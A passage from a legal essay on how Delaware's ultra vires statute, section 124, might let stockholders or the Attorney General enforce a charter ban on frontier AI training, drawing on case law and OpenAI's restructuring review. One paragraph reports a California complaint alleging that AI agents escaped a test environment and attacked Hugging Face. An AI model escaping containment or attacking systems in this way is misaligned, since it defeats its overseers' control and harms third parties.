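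Leaving the supplier out of the suit could cost the AI company a lot. In the first row of the table, the company would pay at most $600 million if the court set the contract aside. If the court stopped the training but left the contract in place, the company would owe $4 billion for computers it could not use as planned, or about $1.1 billion in damages if it broke the contract. The $500 million difference between those damages and the $600 million is the supplier's profit, which gives the company a reason to want the supplier in court and the supplier a reason to stay away. A judge would also have to weigh these costs before stopping the run.

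In most cases the stockholder can simply add the supplier to the suit. Before dismissing *Elster*, Bramhall gave the stockholder a chance to add the option holders. *Chancery Court Denies Rescission of Merger Agreement* (Reder and Haskins, 2020) reports that Delaware judges still take the requirement seriously. In a 2019 case, the buyer of a company wanted to undo the merger agreement but had sued only the former stockholders' appointed representative. Vice Chancellor McCormick held that the buyer had to sue the former stockholders with money at stake.

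A supplier beyond the reach of Delaware's courts is a harder problem. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Allied Chemical & Dye Corp. v. The Steel and Tube Co* (1923), stockholders were trying to undo a sale of the company's assets to an Ohio buyer. They asked the court to stop the company from distributing the almost $33 million in cash it had received. The company argued, among other things, that no Delaware court could undo the sale, because the buyer was an indispensable party and nobody had served it. The court refused the stockholders' request. A foreign cloud provider that stayed out of a section 124(1) suit could leave the stockholder in a similar position, able to ask only for the narrower order against training.

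### A supplier that also owns stock

A court would apply section 124(1) to an ordinary commercial computing contract in the same way whether or not the supplier owns shares in the AI company. The company makes such contracts under section 122(13), its general power to contract.

A supplier that bargains as an investor is in a different position. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) added section 122(18), which lets a corporation make contracts with current or prospective stockholders "in its or their capacity as such". The corporation can promise to take certain actions, to avoid them, or to get someone's consent first. Legislators were responding to the Court of Chancery's ruling in *Moelis* earlier that year, which had required such promises to be in the charter. But no term of such a contract is enforceable against the corporation to the extent that it is "contrary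 to the certificate of incorporation".

Suppose the supplier buys $1 billion of new stock and, in return, the company, whose charter bans frontier training, promises in the investment agreement to train a frontier model on the supplier's computers. The supplier could not enforce that promise, and the company could refuse to perform it without waiting for a stockholder to sue or a court to decide whether the result is fair. The same promise to an outsider would bind the company until a court set the contract aside under section 124(1).

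The limit applies only "to the extent" of the conflict with the charter. If the same agreement committed the company to buy $4 billion of computing, the supplier might still be able to enforce the promise to pay but not the promise to train, unless the ban also covered buying computing for a forbidden training run. Lawyers would also argue about the capacity in which the supplier agreed to each part of the deal, with little case law to guide them. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the justices avoided the substance of the amendment to section 122. The Court of Chancery discussed that amendment in *Dollens*, but the amendment did not apply to cases already pending.

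Investors can also restrict training through section 122(18), which lets a corporation promise an investor that it will not carry out frontier training runs. If the corporation breaks the promise, the investor has the ordinary remedies for breach of contract. The promise doesn't reduce the corporation's power, so other stockholders could not enforce it through section 124(1), and the investor could waive it. The Delaware General Assembly also noted that such contracts create remedies against the corporation only, and that directors still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to perform or break them.

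### *Goodman v. Ladd Estate*

A stockholder who sues the right parties can still lose if the court thinks it unfair to set the contract aside. That happened in *Goodman v. Ladd Estate Co.* (1967), which the Oregon Supreme Court decided under a statute almost identical to section 124.

Walter Liles owned all the common shares of Westover Tower, a company set up to provide housing, and so held all the votes. In September 1961 one of its directors, Edmond Wheatley, borrowed $10,000 from a bank for purposes unrelated to Westover's business. The Ladd Estate Company endorsed Wheatley's note, which made it liable if he failed to pay. In return, Liles and Westover guaranteed Ladd Estate against any loss. Wheatley defaulted, Ladd Estate paid the bank $9,583.61, and Westover refused to reimburse it.

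Morton and Edith Goodman bought all of Westover's common shares from a court-appointed receiver in September 1963. They knew about the guarantee, and the agent who bought the shares for them had concluded that it wasn't binding. They then sued as stockholders to stop Ladd Estate from enforcing the guarantee. Both sides accepted that it was ultra vires.

The court refused the Goodmans an injunction. They argued that it would be "shocking" to make Westover pay for a director's private loan, but Justice Lusk saw nothing unfair in it. Ladd Estate had done what it agreed to do, and the agent's wrong guess about the law did not strengthen the Goodmans' claim. Lusk also rejected the idea that a contract is unfair simply because it is ultra vires. If it were, the exception would apply to every ultra vires contract and defeat the rule.

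Lusk's last reason was that Liles had himself procured the guarantee. A stockholder who takes part in an ultra vires act cannot attack it afterwards, and the Goodmans were in no better position than Liles because they had bought his shares. Lusk added that enforcement would not harm Westover's creditors. Creditors cannot bring this kind of suit, but a court may apparently consider harm to them in deciding what is fair.

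On the same day, in *Ladd Estate Co. v. Wheatley* (1967), the Oregon Supreme Court upheld a judgment against Westover for the debt. Westover argued that the guarantee was an illegal loan to a director, but the court held that a guarantee is not a loan. Westover also argued that an act so far outside its business must have been outside its directors' authority. The court rejected this too, because it would have brought back the old ultra vires defence under another name. An AI company could expect the same answer if it tried to escape a computing contract by arguing that a training ban had left its officers with no authority to sign.

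Oregon's rulings don't bind Delaware judges, and the Goodmans had a weak case because they wanted to avoid a debt after Ladd Estate had already paid out. A stockholder who had opposed the training from the start, and who sued before the supplier had spent much money, would have a far better claim to the court's help. But if a Delaware judge followed Lusk, the stockholder could not get the computing contract set aside just by proving that the company had broken the ban in its charter. Proving that the supplier knew about the ban would help. In a $4 billion deal the supplier probably did know, because the charter is a public document.

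Under the rule about taking part, a founder or major investor who had approved a frontier run could not later sue to stop it, and someone who bought that person's whole stake might also be barred. A court seems less likely to apply the rule to someone who bought a few shares on a stock exchange, where it is hard to tell who owned them before.

The same rule limits an obvious abuse of a suit that requires only one share. A supplier that found a better-paying customer could buy a share in the AI company and ask a court to cancel their contract as ultra vires, much as Pullman used Central's charter to get out of its lease. On Lusk's reasoning, the court should reject the suit because the supplier took part in the act it is attacking.

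## Suits by the corporation and by the Attorney General

Once a training run is over, a stockholder has nothing left to stop under section 124(1). Under section 124(2), the corporation can claim "loss or damage" from a current or former officer or director whose "unauthorized act" caused it. The text doesn't provide for an injunction, so section 124(2) can prevent a forbidden run only if directors fear having to pay for one.

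The board normally decides whether the corporation sues, and few boards will sue their own members. But if the company changes hands, new directors may be willing to sue the old ones. If a failed training run bankrupts the company, a receiver or trustee can bring the claim. Otherwise, stockholders have to bring it on the corporation's behalf in a derivative suit.

Section 124(2) allows claims only against officers and directors, so it doesn't cover the engineers who carried out the training run, the company that rented out the computers, or a controlling investor who holds no office. North Carolina's nonprofit corporation statute also allows such claims against employees and agents.

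### Proving that a forbidden run lost money

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on a training run that its charter forbids. If the model earns only $200 million, the company has lost $800 million and can try to recover it from its directors. But if the model earns $3 billion, the company has made $2 billion, and the directors will answer that there is no loss to recover.

A stockholder could reply that the company would have earned more by obeying the charter. If using the same computers for permitted products would have earned $2.5 billion in profit, the run left the company $500 million worse off. But that comparison depends on an estimate of profits the company never made, and the directors' experts would dispute it.

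If an accident forced the company to pay $5 billion to people the model harmed, the profit would become a $3 billion loss, which the company could claim from the directors. The injured people could not use section 124(2) themselves, and any harm the company didn't pay for would not count toward its loss.

Directors and officers sometimes profit from a decision that costs the company nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charity, repeats an older rule that people in positions of trust are disloyal if they profit from confidential information, even when nobody loses by it. An officer who bought a chip maker's shares before a secret training run might have to give up the gain. The claim would be for disloyalty rather than under section 124(2), which covers only loss or damage.

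### Getting past the board

To sue on the corporation's behalf, a stockholder must satisfy Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 by either demanding that the board bring the claim or pleading specific facts showing that a demand would have been futile. Making the demand is risky because it concedes that the board can judge the matter fairly, and courts then usually respect a refusal.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). For each director, judges ask whether the director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone to whom either applies. The suit can go ahead only if the answer is yes on at least one of these points for at least half the board, which means five directors on a board of nine. If five directors approved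 a forbidden run and two of them have since left, the stockholder may not reach that number.

Section 327 also requires the stockholder to have owned stock at the time of the wrong. Someone who buys a share after hearing about a training run could ask for an injunction against the rest of it, but generally could not sue the directors for starting it.

Another obstacle is that many charters, like SRA's, excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as section 102(b)(7) allows. Such a clause would protect a director who approved a run without realising that it broke the ban, but not one who knew about the ban and ignored it. It also makes a demand harder to avoid, since a director doesn't face a substantial likelihood of liability for conduct that the charter excuses. Before the case has properly begun, the stockholder therefore needs specific evidence of what the directors knew. The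 obvious place to look is the board minutes, which stockholders with a proper purpose have a statutory right to inspect.

Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter has been able to excuse senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in suits by the corporation or on its behalf, which include every suit under section 124(2). A chief executive who carelessly started a training run that the charter forbids could therefore owe damages even if the directors who carelessly approved it did not.

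Section 124(2) allows a plaintiff to assert the corporation's lack of power in a suit for damages, but nothing in it makes directors liable without fault. Its wording therefore gives little support to the argument that it creates a separate liability for acts beyond the corporation's power, which these clauses wouldn't cover because they excuse only breaches of duty. Stockholders can still add an ordinary claim for breach of duty. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* notes, in summarising *SEPTA*, that section 124 doesn't limit those suits.

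### What counts as "unauthorized business"

Under section 124(3), the Attorney General can raise a corporation's lack of power in a suit to dissolve it or to stop it from "the transaction of unauthorized business". The Attorney General doesn't need to own shares, show a loss to the company or have the board's cooperation.

That phrase differs from the wording of the other two suits. A stockholder can ask a court to stop "any act or acts", and the corporation can sue over an "unauthorized act". A company could argue that the legislature chose a different word deliberately, and that "business" means a continuing line of activity. Section 122(8) supports this argument somewhat by listing the conduct of a corporation's business separately from the carrying on of its operations. An AI company would say that its business is selling AI services, which its charter allows, and that training is only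 one of the operations that support it.

The state could point to section 122(12), which lets a corporation "transact any lawful business" that its board finds to be in aid of governmental authority. The legislature probably did not mean to exclude a single job for the government. The state could also argue that a training run costing billions of dollars is a large part of what the company does.

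These arguments rest on the statute's wording rather than on decided cases, but "business" seems somewhat narrower than "act". If a baking company buys a cargo ship, the purchase is an act, and running a shipping line is a business. Training one frontier model after another is more like running the shipping line. A single forbidden training run by a company that had otherwise kept to its charter is harder to call a business, and a stockholder's suit would fit it better.

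Section 124(3) is wider in other ways. Only section 124(1) requires every party to a contract to be in court, so a supplier's absence would be less of a problem for the Attorney General. The words about dissolution also don't refer to future business, so the state could perhaps rely on a training run that the company had already finished.

Dissolution would not get rid of the model, however. A dissolved corporation sells its assets, pays its creditors and distributes what is left. It could sell the model's weights to a buyer whose charter does not ban training.

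### The 1954 school boycott case

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954) suggests that a judge might hesitate even when the state is the plaintiff. The case predates section 124 and arose under the separate power to revoke charters, now in section 284.

The defendant was a segregationist nonprofit corporation. In September 1954, protests over the admission of eleven Black students closed Milford High School. The association then held meetings and urged a boycott. When the school reopened, only about a third of the students attended. Attorney General H. Albert Young sued to revoke the association's charter and asked for a preliminary injunction suspending all its activities.

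Vice Chancellor Marvel found that the association had actively encouraged people to break the school attendance laws, and he described its activities as "in excess of the powers granted in its charter". But he refused the injunction because the boycott had achieved its aim and no longer threatened attendance, and he was not convinced that the association's other activities threatened the state with irreparable injury. He also thought the order would affect the corporation as completely as "a death sentence", and he was wary of restricting political speech.

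An order against one training run would be much narrower than the one Young wanted and would raise fewer questions about speech. But a judge who followed Marvel would expect the Attorney General to show both that the charter forbade the run and that the run threatened the public. Marvel observed that courts asked to revoke a charter usually look for sustained fraud, immorality or breaches of statute, and a developer that had broken only its own charter would not fit that description.

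### *Oberly v. Kirby*

The Attorney General also has a power against charities that comes from Delaware's common law, which judges develop through their decisions, rather than from section 124. This power is meant to protect the people a charity exists to benefit, and Attorney General Charles Oberly used it in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

The Kirby Foundation was a charitable nonstock corporation that Fred M. Kirby founded in 1931. In 1985 four of his grandchildren were its directors, and 80% of its assets were shares in the Alleghany Corporation, which his grandson, also called Fred, chaired. Federal tax law gave the Foundation until 1986 to sell most of the shares or pay an extra tax. The directors traded them to Alleghany for about two million American Express shares, at market prices. All four directors owned large amounts of Alleghany stock themselves, so they had a conflict of interest.

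The family later fell out over control of the Foundation, and Oberly joined the lawsuit. He argued that the exchange was unfair, partly because Alleghany saved $26 million in tax and shared none of it. He wanted the court to appoint independent directors, who would get an investment bank's opinion and then decide whether to accept the deal. He didn't ask the court to undo the exchange itself.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against him. The Foundation had to sell, and other buyers would probably have demanded a discount, so the market price was fair.

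The ultra vires statement comes from another part of the opinion, about Fred's decision to make his wife and children the Foundation's members and remove his siblings from the board. The justices said that a charity has a limited purpose rather than a general business purpose, so the people who control it have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Any action that posed "a palpable and identifiable threat to those goals", or put the assets in jeopardy, "would be contrary to the Certificate and hence ultra vires". They found no such threat in Fred's choices. The Foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while he ran it.

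On this reasoning, a charity's general purpose can make an act ultra vires even if the charter doesn't specifically forbid it. According to a footnote, if independent directors approved a transaction that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets, their approval would be "an ultra vires act and therefore not legally binding".

That footnote is hard to reconcile with section 124, under which a lack of power does not by itself make an act invalid. The justices never cited the section, and they did not need to decide the point because no independent directors had approved the exchange. The two could be reconciled by reading the footnote as concerning only the directors' approval. The transaction might then remain valid under section 124, but the directors' vote would not prevent the Attorney General from challenging it.

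The case also shows that delay can defeat a good claim. The charter required at least three members, and Fred had been the only one for eleven years. The justices thought a timely suit to make him appoint others would have succeeded, but he had already filled the vacancies by the time anyone sued.

### The argument against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the Attorneys General of Delaware and California, used *Oberly* against OpenAI. Its signatories included law professors, former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

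OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company under its control to raise money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

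The nonprofit's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI developer was so important to the nonprofit's purpose that giving up that control would pose the kind of threat *Oberly* described and would therefore be ultra vires. They cited the footnote to show that disinterested directors' approval would not settle the matter.

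They also argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because it could not buy the same influence over AGI elsewhere. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

The comparison shows a real difference from *Oberly*, in which the Foundation swapped one block of shares for another of similar value and carried on as before. But OpenAI's directors could have cited the same opinion, which warns courts not to second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions by the people who run a charity. The directors could have argued that OpenAI's mission depended on staying at the forefront of AI, which required more investment. The signatories replied that competitive strength helps the mission only indirectly, and that OpenAI had not explained why raising money meant giving up nonprofit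 control.

Section 124(3) would have been an awkward basis for the signatories' request, since a single restructuring looks more like an act than a business. The common-law power avoids that problem, but it protects charities, so it would not let the Attorney General enforce a training ban in the charter of an ordinary for-profit developer. The signatories also did not argue that training frontier models was itself ultra vires. They accepted building AGI as one way for OpenAI to pursue its mission.

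### Conditions instead of a lawsuit

OpenAI changed its plan before either Attorney General took the argument to court. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, its lawyers told California's Attorney General in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that critics were trying to stop a restructuring OpenAI was no longer considering. The response addressed a different petition and did not discuss *Oberly*.

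Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's reorganization in October 2024. Her office disclosed the review in a brief in Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). The office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the investment bank from the *Moelis* case.

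The review ended on 28 October 2025 with a "Statement of No Objection" and no lawsuit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return. The nonprofit alone appoints the public benefit corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

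California's review ended similarly. OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office, and Attorney General Rob Bonta referred to "extensive negotiations" in the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The open letter's signatories got the continued nonprofit control they had asked for, but it is hard to know how much their ultra vires argument contributed. Delaware's announcement mentions neither ultra vires nor section 124. The commitments don't ban training, and the announcement refers to halting a model's release rather than its development.

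Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had asked for much more. It urged them to have the nonprofit dissolved because it had become "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. The nonprofit's assets, including control of the business, would have gone to independent charities. Even that remedy would have changed who controlled the training without stopping it.

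Jennings's decision probably makes a later challenge to the restructuring harder. In *Oberly*, the justices wrote that an Attorney General who fails to challenge a conflicted transaction "would effectively ratify it" for the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI has also used the approvals against Musk, accusing him of trying to "usurp" the two Attorneys General's authority by challenging the restructuring in court, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. But approving a restructuring does not authorise everything the company does afterwards.

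Oberly had complained that a charity's beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The justices replied that Delaware law places that responsibility on the Attorney General, an elected politician. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for advertising in the Democratic primary for the office.

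Jennings's department has continued to investigate OpenAI. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the department subpoenaed the company after an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California has sued over the same attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state is suing under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it does not have to prove that OpenAI exceeded its corporate powers.

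## Whether a ban in the purpose clause limits corporate power

Section 124 applies when a corporation acts "without capacity or power", and it doesn't mention purposes. Founders who wanted to ban frontier training might still put the ban in the purpose clause. If the company later trained a frontier model, it could argue that it had departed from its stated purpose but had always had the power to train. If that argument is right, a stockholder could not use section 124(1) to stop the training.

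This argument relies on a real distinction between purposes and powers. *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, a chapter in a law book, calls them "fundamentally different" and describes powers as the methods a company may use to pursue its purpose.

Frontier training doesn't fit neatly as either a corporate purpose or a corporate power. A company that sells AI services could call training a method of making its product, but training may also be most of what the company does. If training is a method, a charter that forbids it limits a power, wherever in the charter the ban appears.

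### From purposes to powers

A purpose clause can exclude frontier training by listing only other businesses, such as writing software for hospitals. It can also allow any lawful activity but ban frontier training, since section 102(a)(3) makes the all-purpose clause subject to "express limitations, if any". Because the limitation must be express, a court is unlikely to find one in a general promise to develop AI safely.

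Section 121(a) gives a company powers beyond those listed in section 122, but only if they are "necessary or convenient" to its purposes. A company whose purposes exclude frontier training would struggle to show that section 121(a) gives it the power to do that training. If its charter merely listed hospital software as its purpose, it could argue that a frontier model would help it write better hospital software, but an express ban leaves little room for that argument.

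Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit the corporation's powers directly. Section 102 does not require founders to put such a limit under a separate heading, so one sentence in the purpose clause could narrow both the purposes and the powers.

The sections just after section 124 also use the word "power" for entire lines of business. Under section 125 of the Delaware Code, no corporation has "the power to conduct a private business or trade school" unless the state's Department of Education has endorsed its approval on the charter. Section 126 likewise treats banking as a power. So in this part of the statute, a power can be the ability to engage in a business at all, as well as a method such as signing a contract.

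The structure of section 124 gives another reason to read "capacity or power" as including purposes. The three exceptions let plaintiffs raise "such lack of capacity or power", and the word "such" ties them to the general rule. If breaking a purpose clause is outside the exceptions, it is also outside the general rule's protection, and a company might again cite its own purposes to escape a contract, as the Ashbury company did in 1875. The General Assembly is very unlikely to have meant to keep that defence.

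An AI company could avoid this awkward result by arguing that purpose clauses no longer affect a corporation's capacity or power. The clause would bind only the directors, and the company's contracts would be valid without section 124. Mr Justice Blackburn took a similar view of the Ashbury company's memorandum before the House of Lords rejected it. The argument is coherent, but section 124 would then apply to very little, since most of the famous ultra vires disputes were about companies that had acted outside their authorised business.

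### Ultra vires and the authorised business

The heading of section 124 includes the term "ultra vires", which lawyers have long used for acts outside a corporation's business. *Ultra Vires Reform* (Goldenberg 2023), a law reform paper from Alberta, quotes the definition in the American legal encyclopaedia *Corpus Juris Secundum*. In its "primary sense" the term describes transactions outside the objects of the corporation "and therefore beyond the powers" that the legislature gave it. On this definition, a corporation has no power to act outside its objects. The encyclopaedia also notes that people have applied the term to acts that break a statute or offend public policy.

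Yosifon (2013) notes in *Corporate Aid of Governmental Authority* that under the early general incorporation laws, the state could dissolve a company that entered a business its charter did not authorise, or get an injunction against it. Section 124(3) preserves both remedies.

The wartime power in the 1967 statute also suggests that a purpose clause can limit corporate power. It applied "notwithstanding the business or purposes" in the charter, and those words would have been unnecessary if purposes had never restricted what a corporation could do.

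In 1966, a New York court considered a breach of a purpose clause under a statute that Delaware's closely resembles. The New York State Senate's *Defense of ultra vires* sets out that statute, section 203, which, like Delaware's, refers to a corporation "without capacity or power" and lets a shareholder sue for an injunction. According to Pfotenhauer's summary of the case, *711 Kings Highway Corp. v. F.I.M.'s Marine Repair Serv., Inc.*, a landlord had leased a building to a marine repair company for use as a movie theatre, although the company's charter restricted its purposes to marine activities. The landlord asked the court to declare the lease invalid.

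The landlord could not use the tenant's charter in this way because section 203 reserves the objection for other plaintiffs, as Casebriefs' *711 Kings Highway Corp. v. F.I.M.'s Marine Repair Service, Inc.* explains. A later opinion published by the New York Courts cites the case for the rule that section 203 bars the objection even before either side has performed the contract.

The landlord's complaint was about showing films, which is a separate matter from whether the tenant could sign a lease, but the court still treated the case as one about capacity or power. An AI company that rented computers for a forbidden training run would be in much the same position as the tenant, because renting computers is an ordinary corporate power and the charter would forbid only what the company did with them.

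The case is a limited guide to Delaware law. It was decided by the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court despite its name. The landlord would have lost even if purpose clauses had no effect on power, because the lease would then have been valid. New York's list of corporate powers is also expressly subject to the corporation's purposes, while Delaware's list in section 122 has no such general condition.

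A Connecticut decision about a lunch club went further and inferred the club's powers from its purpose. According to the extract in Lumen Learning's *Ultra Vires Acts*, the club's certificate gave it the purpose of serving lunch to its members but listed no powers. The court concluded that the club had only the incidental powers it needed for that purpose. It was not formed as a men-only club, so it had no implied power to exclude women. The court also noted that Connecticut's statute let a member sue over an ultra vires act.

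A Delaware AI company could base its best argument on section 122, so it would not depend on implied powers as the club did.

### Dividing a training run into ordinary acts

Section 122 gives every Delaware corporation 18 kinds of power, and a training run uses several of them. The company hires engineers under section 122(5). It buys or leases chips under section 122(4), which also covers the power to "use" personal property wherever it is. It borrows money and signs contracts for computing and electricity under section 122(13). A lawyer for the company could find a statutory power for each part of the run, then argue that the company therefore had the power to do the whole, and that the ban restricted only what the directors ought to do.

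The statute's wording gives this argument some support. Section 121(a) begins "In addition to the powers enumerated in § 122", so its condition about purposes may apply only to powers outside that list. Section 122 also ties only some of its powers to the company's business. A corporation may lend money "for its corporate purposes", and it may guarantee an unrelated company's debts if that is necessary or convenient to its own business. The powers to hold property and to make ordinary contracts have no such condition, and judges often assume that such omissions are deliberate.

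Folk, whose draft became section 124, understood section 121 differently. He thought it made all corporate powers subordinate to the purposes in the charter, though he expected this to matter little because most companies stated their purposes so broadly. His draft of section 121 contained the words "in addition to", so he apparently saw no conflict between them and his view. A judge might still give the section's grammar more weight than Folk's reading.

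A more serious difficulty for the company is that any business can be broken down into acts that section 122 allows. A trade school rents rooms, hires teachers and signs contracts with students, but section 125 still requires it to have a further power to operate. A company that takes deposits borrows money under contracts with its customers, yet section 126 forbids it to carry on that business. A corporation can therefore have all the ordinary powers that a business requires and still lack the power to run the business. Section 122(8) is consistent with this, because it gives a corporation the power to conduct "its business" rather than any business.

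The company could reply that the legislature wrote sections 125 and 126 as limits on corporate power, while private founders write a purpose clause. But section 102(b)(1) lets founders limit a corporation's powers too. To answer that point, the company would have to show that no charter can reduce the powers in section 122.

### "Whether or not so provided"

The company could rely on wording added in 2024. Section 122, as the Delaware General Assembly enacted it in 1967, gave every corporation "power to" do the things on its list. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2024), which added section 122(18), also changed the section's opening, so that every corporation now has these powers "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation".

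Taken literally, the new words could give every corporation a minimum set of powers that its charter cannot remove. If a charter forbade the company to borrow, the company would still have the power to borrow, because section 122 grants it whether or not the charter provides for it. The clause against borrowing would then conflict with the statute and have no effect, since section 102(b)(1) allows charter provisions only if they are not "contrary to the laws of this State".

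Other parts of the statute could support that reading. Section 122(1) gives a corporation perpetual existence "unless a limited period of duration is stated" in its charter, which shows how the legislature could have allowed for charter limits elsewhere in the list. According to an article on FindLaw, Delaware lawyers also typically recommended limiting a power that the statute gives to directors or stockholders only if the relevant section expressly allowed for a limit. The opening of section 122 contains no such permission, though the article did not address the powers of the corporation itself.

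The words also have a narrower meaning, as a default rule for charters that are silent. If a charter doesn't mention borrowing, the corporation can borrow, but its founders can change that default by writing a limit into the charter.

The bill's synopsis supports this second meaning. In it, the Delaware State Senate stated that the new opening "clarifies existing law", except for the new section 122(18). The powers in section 122 apply if a charter is silent, but a corporation "may limit these default powers" in its charter. The synopsis cites section 102(b)(1) as one source of that right.

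It also gives the example of a charter that denies the corporation the power to make particular types of contract with its stockholders. A charter can therefore remove part of a power and leave the rest in place. A training ban would have to do this, since the company would keep its power to use computers for everything else.

A synopsis is not part of the law, and a judge who found section 122 clear could disregard it. But reading section 122 as a fixed minimum that no charter can reduce fits badly with the rest of the statute. Section 122 covers most of what an ordinary company does, so section 102(b)(1), which lets a charter limit the corporation's powers, would have little left to apply to. Section 122(18) also makes a corporation's promise to a stockholder unenforceable to the extent that it is contrary to the charter, which would be a strange condition if a charter could not restrict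 the corporation's contracts.

The origin of the list makes a fixed minimum even less likely. Yosifon quotes Folk as wanting the list to remove any doubt about a Delaware corporation's "plenitude of power". Samuel Arsht, a Delaware lawyer who reviewed the proposed additions for the revision committee, replied that nobody would seriously doubt that corporations already had these powers. He thought listing them might make the statute more appealing by giving it "an appearance of modernity".

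The committee's minutes from May 1965 record that it at first rejected three of the additions, apparently including the power to make contracts and borrow. The drafters therefore probably did not mean to prevent charters from limiting that power. Folk also expected some companies to restrict their statutory powers. He recommended the rule, now in section 102, that a charter need not repeat those powers, and he noted that closely held companies sometimes wanted clauses limiting them.

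The choice between a default and a fixed minimum affects some charter provisions more than others.

| What the charter provides | If section 122 sets defaults | If section 122 sets a fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about buying computing | The company can buy it | The company can buy it |
| No buying of computing for frontier training | The company has no power to buy it for that use | The clause probably fails, and the company can buy it |
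| No frontier training | The company has no power to train | The company probably still has no power to train |

The last row is the least certain. On the fixed-minimum reading, the company would have an unalterable power to own chips, hire engineers and sign contracts. But section 122 doesn't list training AI models, just as it doesn't list baking or shipping, so the ban would not contradict any item in it. The company would have to argue that training is just a use of its property, and sections 125 and 126 are strong evidence against judging a business by its parts. A stockholder might therefore be able to stop the training run but not the purchase of the chips.

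### Texas and the District of Columbia

The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Ultra Vires Acts* expressly covers purposes. Exceeding the purposes in a corporation's certificate of formation (the Texas name for a charter) does not invalidate an act, but a shareholder seeking an injunction may argue that the act exceeds them. A Texas corporation with a training ban in its purpose clause could not defeat the suit by arguing that the ban limits its purposes and not its powers.

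The Texas section also covers acts that conflict with a charter's limits on how officers or directors may use the corporation's statutory powers. If a Texas charter forbade buying computing for frontier training, a shareholder could rely on that part without showing that the corporation itself had lost a power. The Texas Attorney General may also ask a court to stop "an unauthorized act", wording that avoids the doubt in Delaware about whether one training run counts as "unauthorized business".

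An AI company in Delaware could use the Texas wording in its favour. Under Texas law, a corporation's lack of capacity can never be the basis of a claim or a defence, but shareholders can sue over acts outside the corporation's purposes. Texas legislators evidently distinguished capacity from purposes. The company would argue that Delaware's legislature could also have included "purposes" in section 124 but did not.

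The Code of the District of Columbia supports the opposite reading. Its section titled "Ultra vires" mentions only a corporation's "power to act", not its purposes or capacity. If "power" did not include the effect of a purpose clause, the section would omit the acts most often called ultra vires and would not protect a contract outside the corporation's purposes. The more natural reading of "power to act" includes limits that come from the authorised business, and Delaware's phrase "capacity or power" is, if anything, wider.

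A judge can probably infer little from the difference between Delaware and Texas law about what Delaware's legislators intended. They worked from Folk's draft and did not deliberately choose between "purpose" and "power". The draft followed the Model Business Corporation Act almost word for word, as New York's statute did.

### The missing Delaware decision

The better reading is that an express ban on frontier training limits the corporation's power even if it appears only in the purpose clause. Noble, Laster and Hamermesh disagreed about how far section 124 reaches, but on all three views it would cover a forbidden line of business. Noble and Laster, the two judges, did not have to decide the point.

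No Delaware court appears to have used section 124(1) to stop a company from breaking its purpose clause. There also seems to be no ruling on whether the condition in section 121(a) applies to the powers listed in section 122, or on whether the opening words added in 2024 set defaults or a fixed minimum. Yosifon called section 122 "a textual mess" in 2013, and the 2024 amendment added another phrase that is open to dispute.

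If an AI company persuaded a court to adopt the narrow reading, it would also lose section 124's protection. A stockholder could then challenge a banned act as an ordinary breach of the charter, as the plaintiffs did in *Carsanaro*, even after the company had completed it. Founders can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the ban as a limit on the corporation's powers as well as its purposes.

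## How existing AI charters and possible training bans would fare

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's charter appears to forbid frontier training. Each states a mission, and OpenAI's also restricts what its directors may consider when deciding safety questions. A stockholder suing under section 124(1) to stop a training run at either company would have to find a limit on corporate power in those provisions.

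### OpenAI's mission and safety rule

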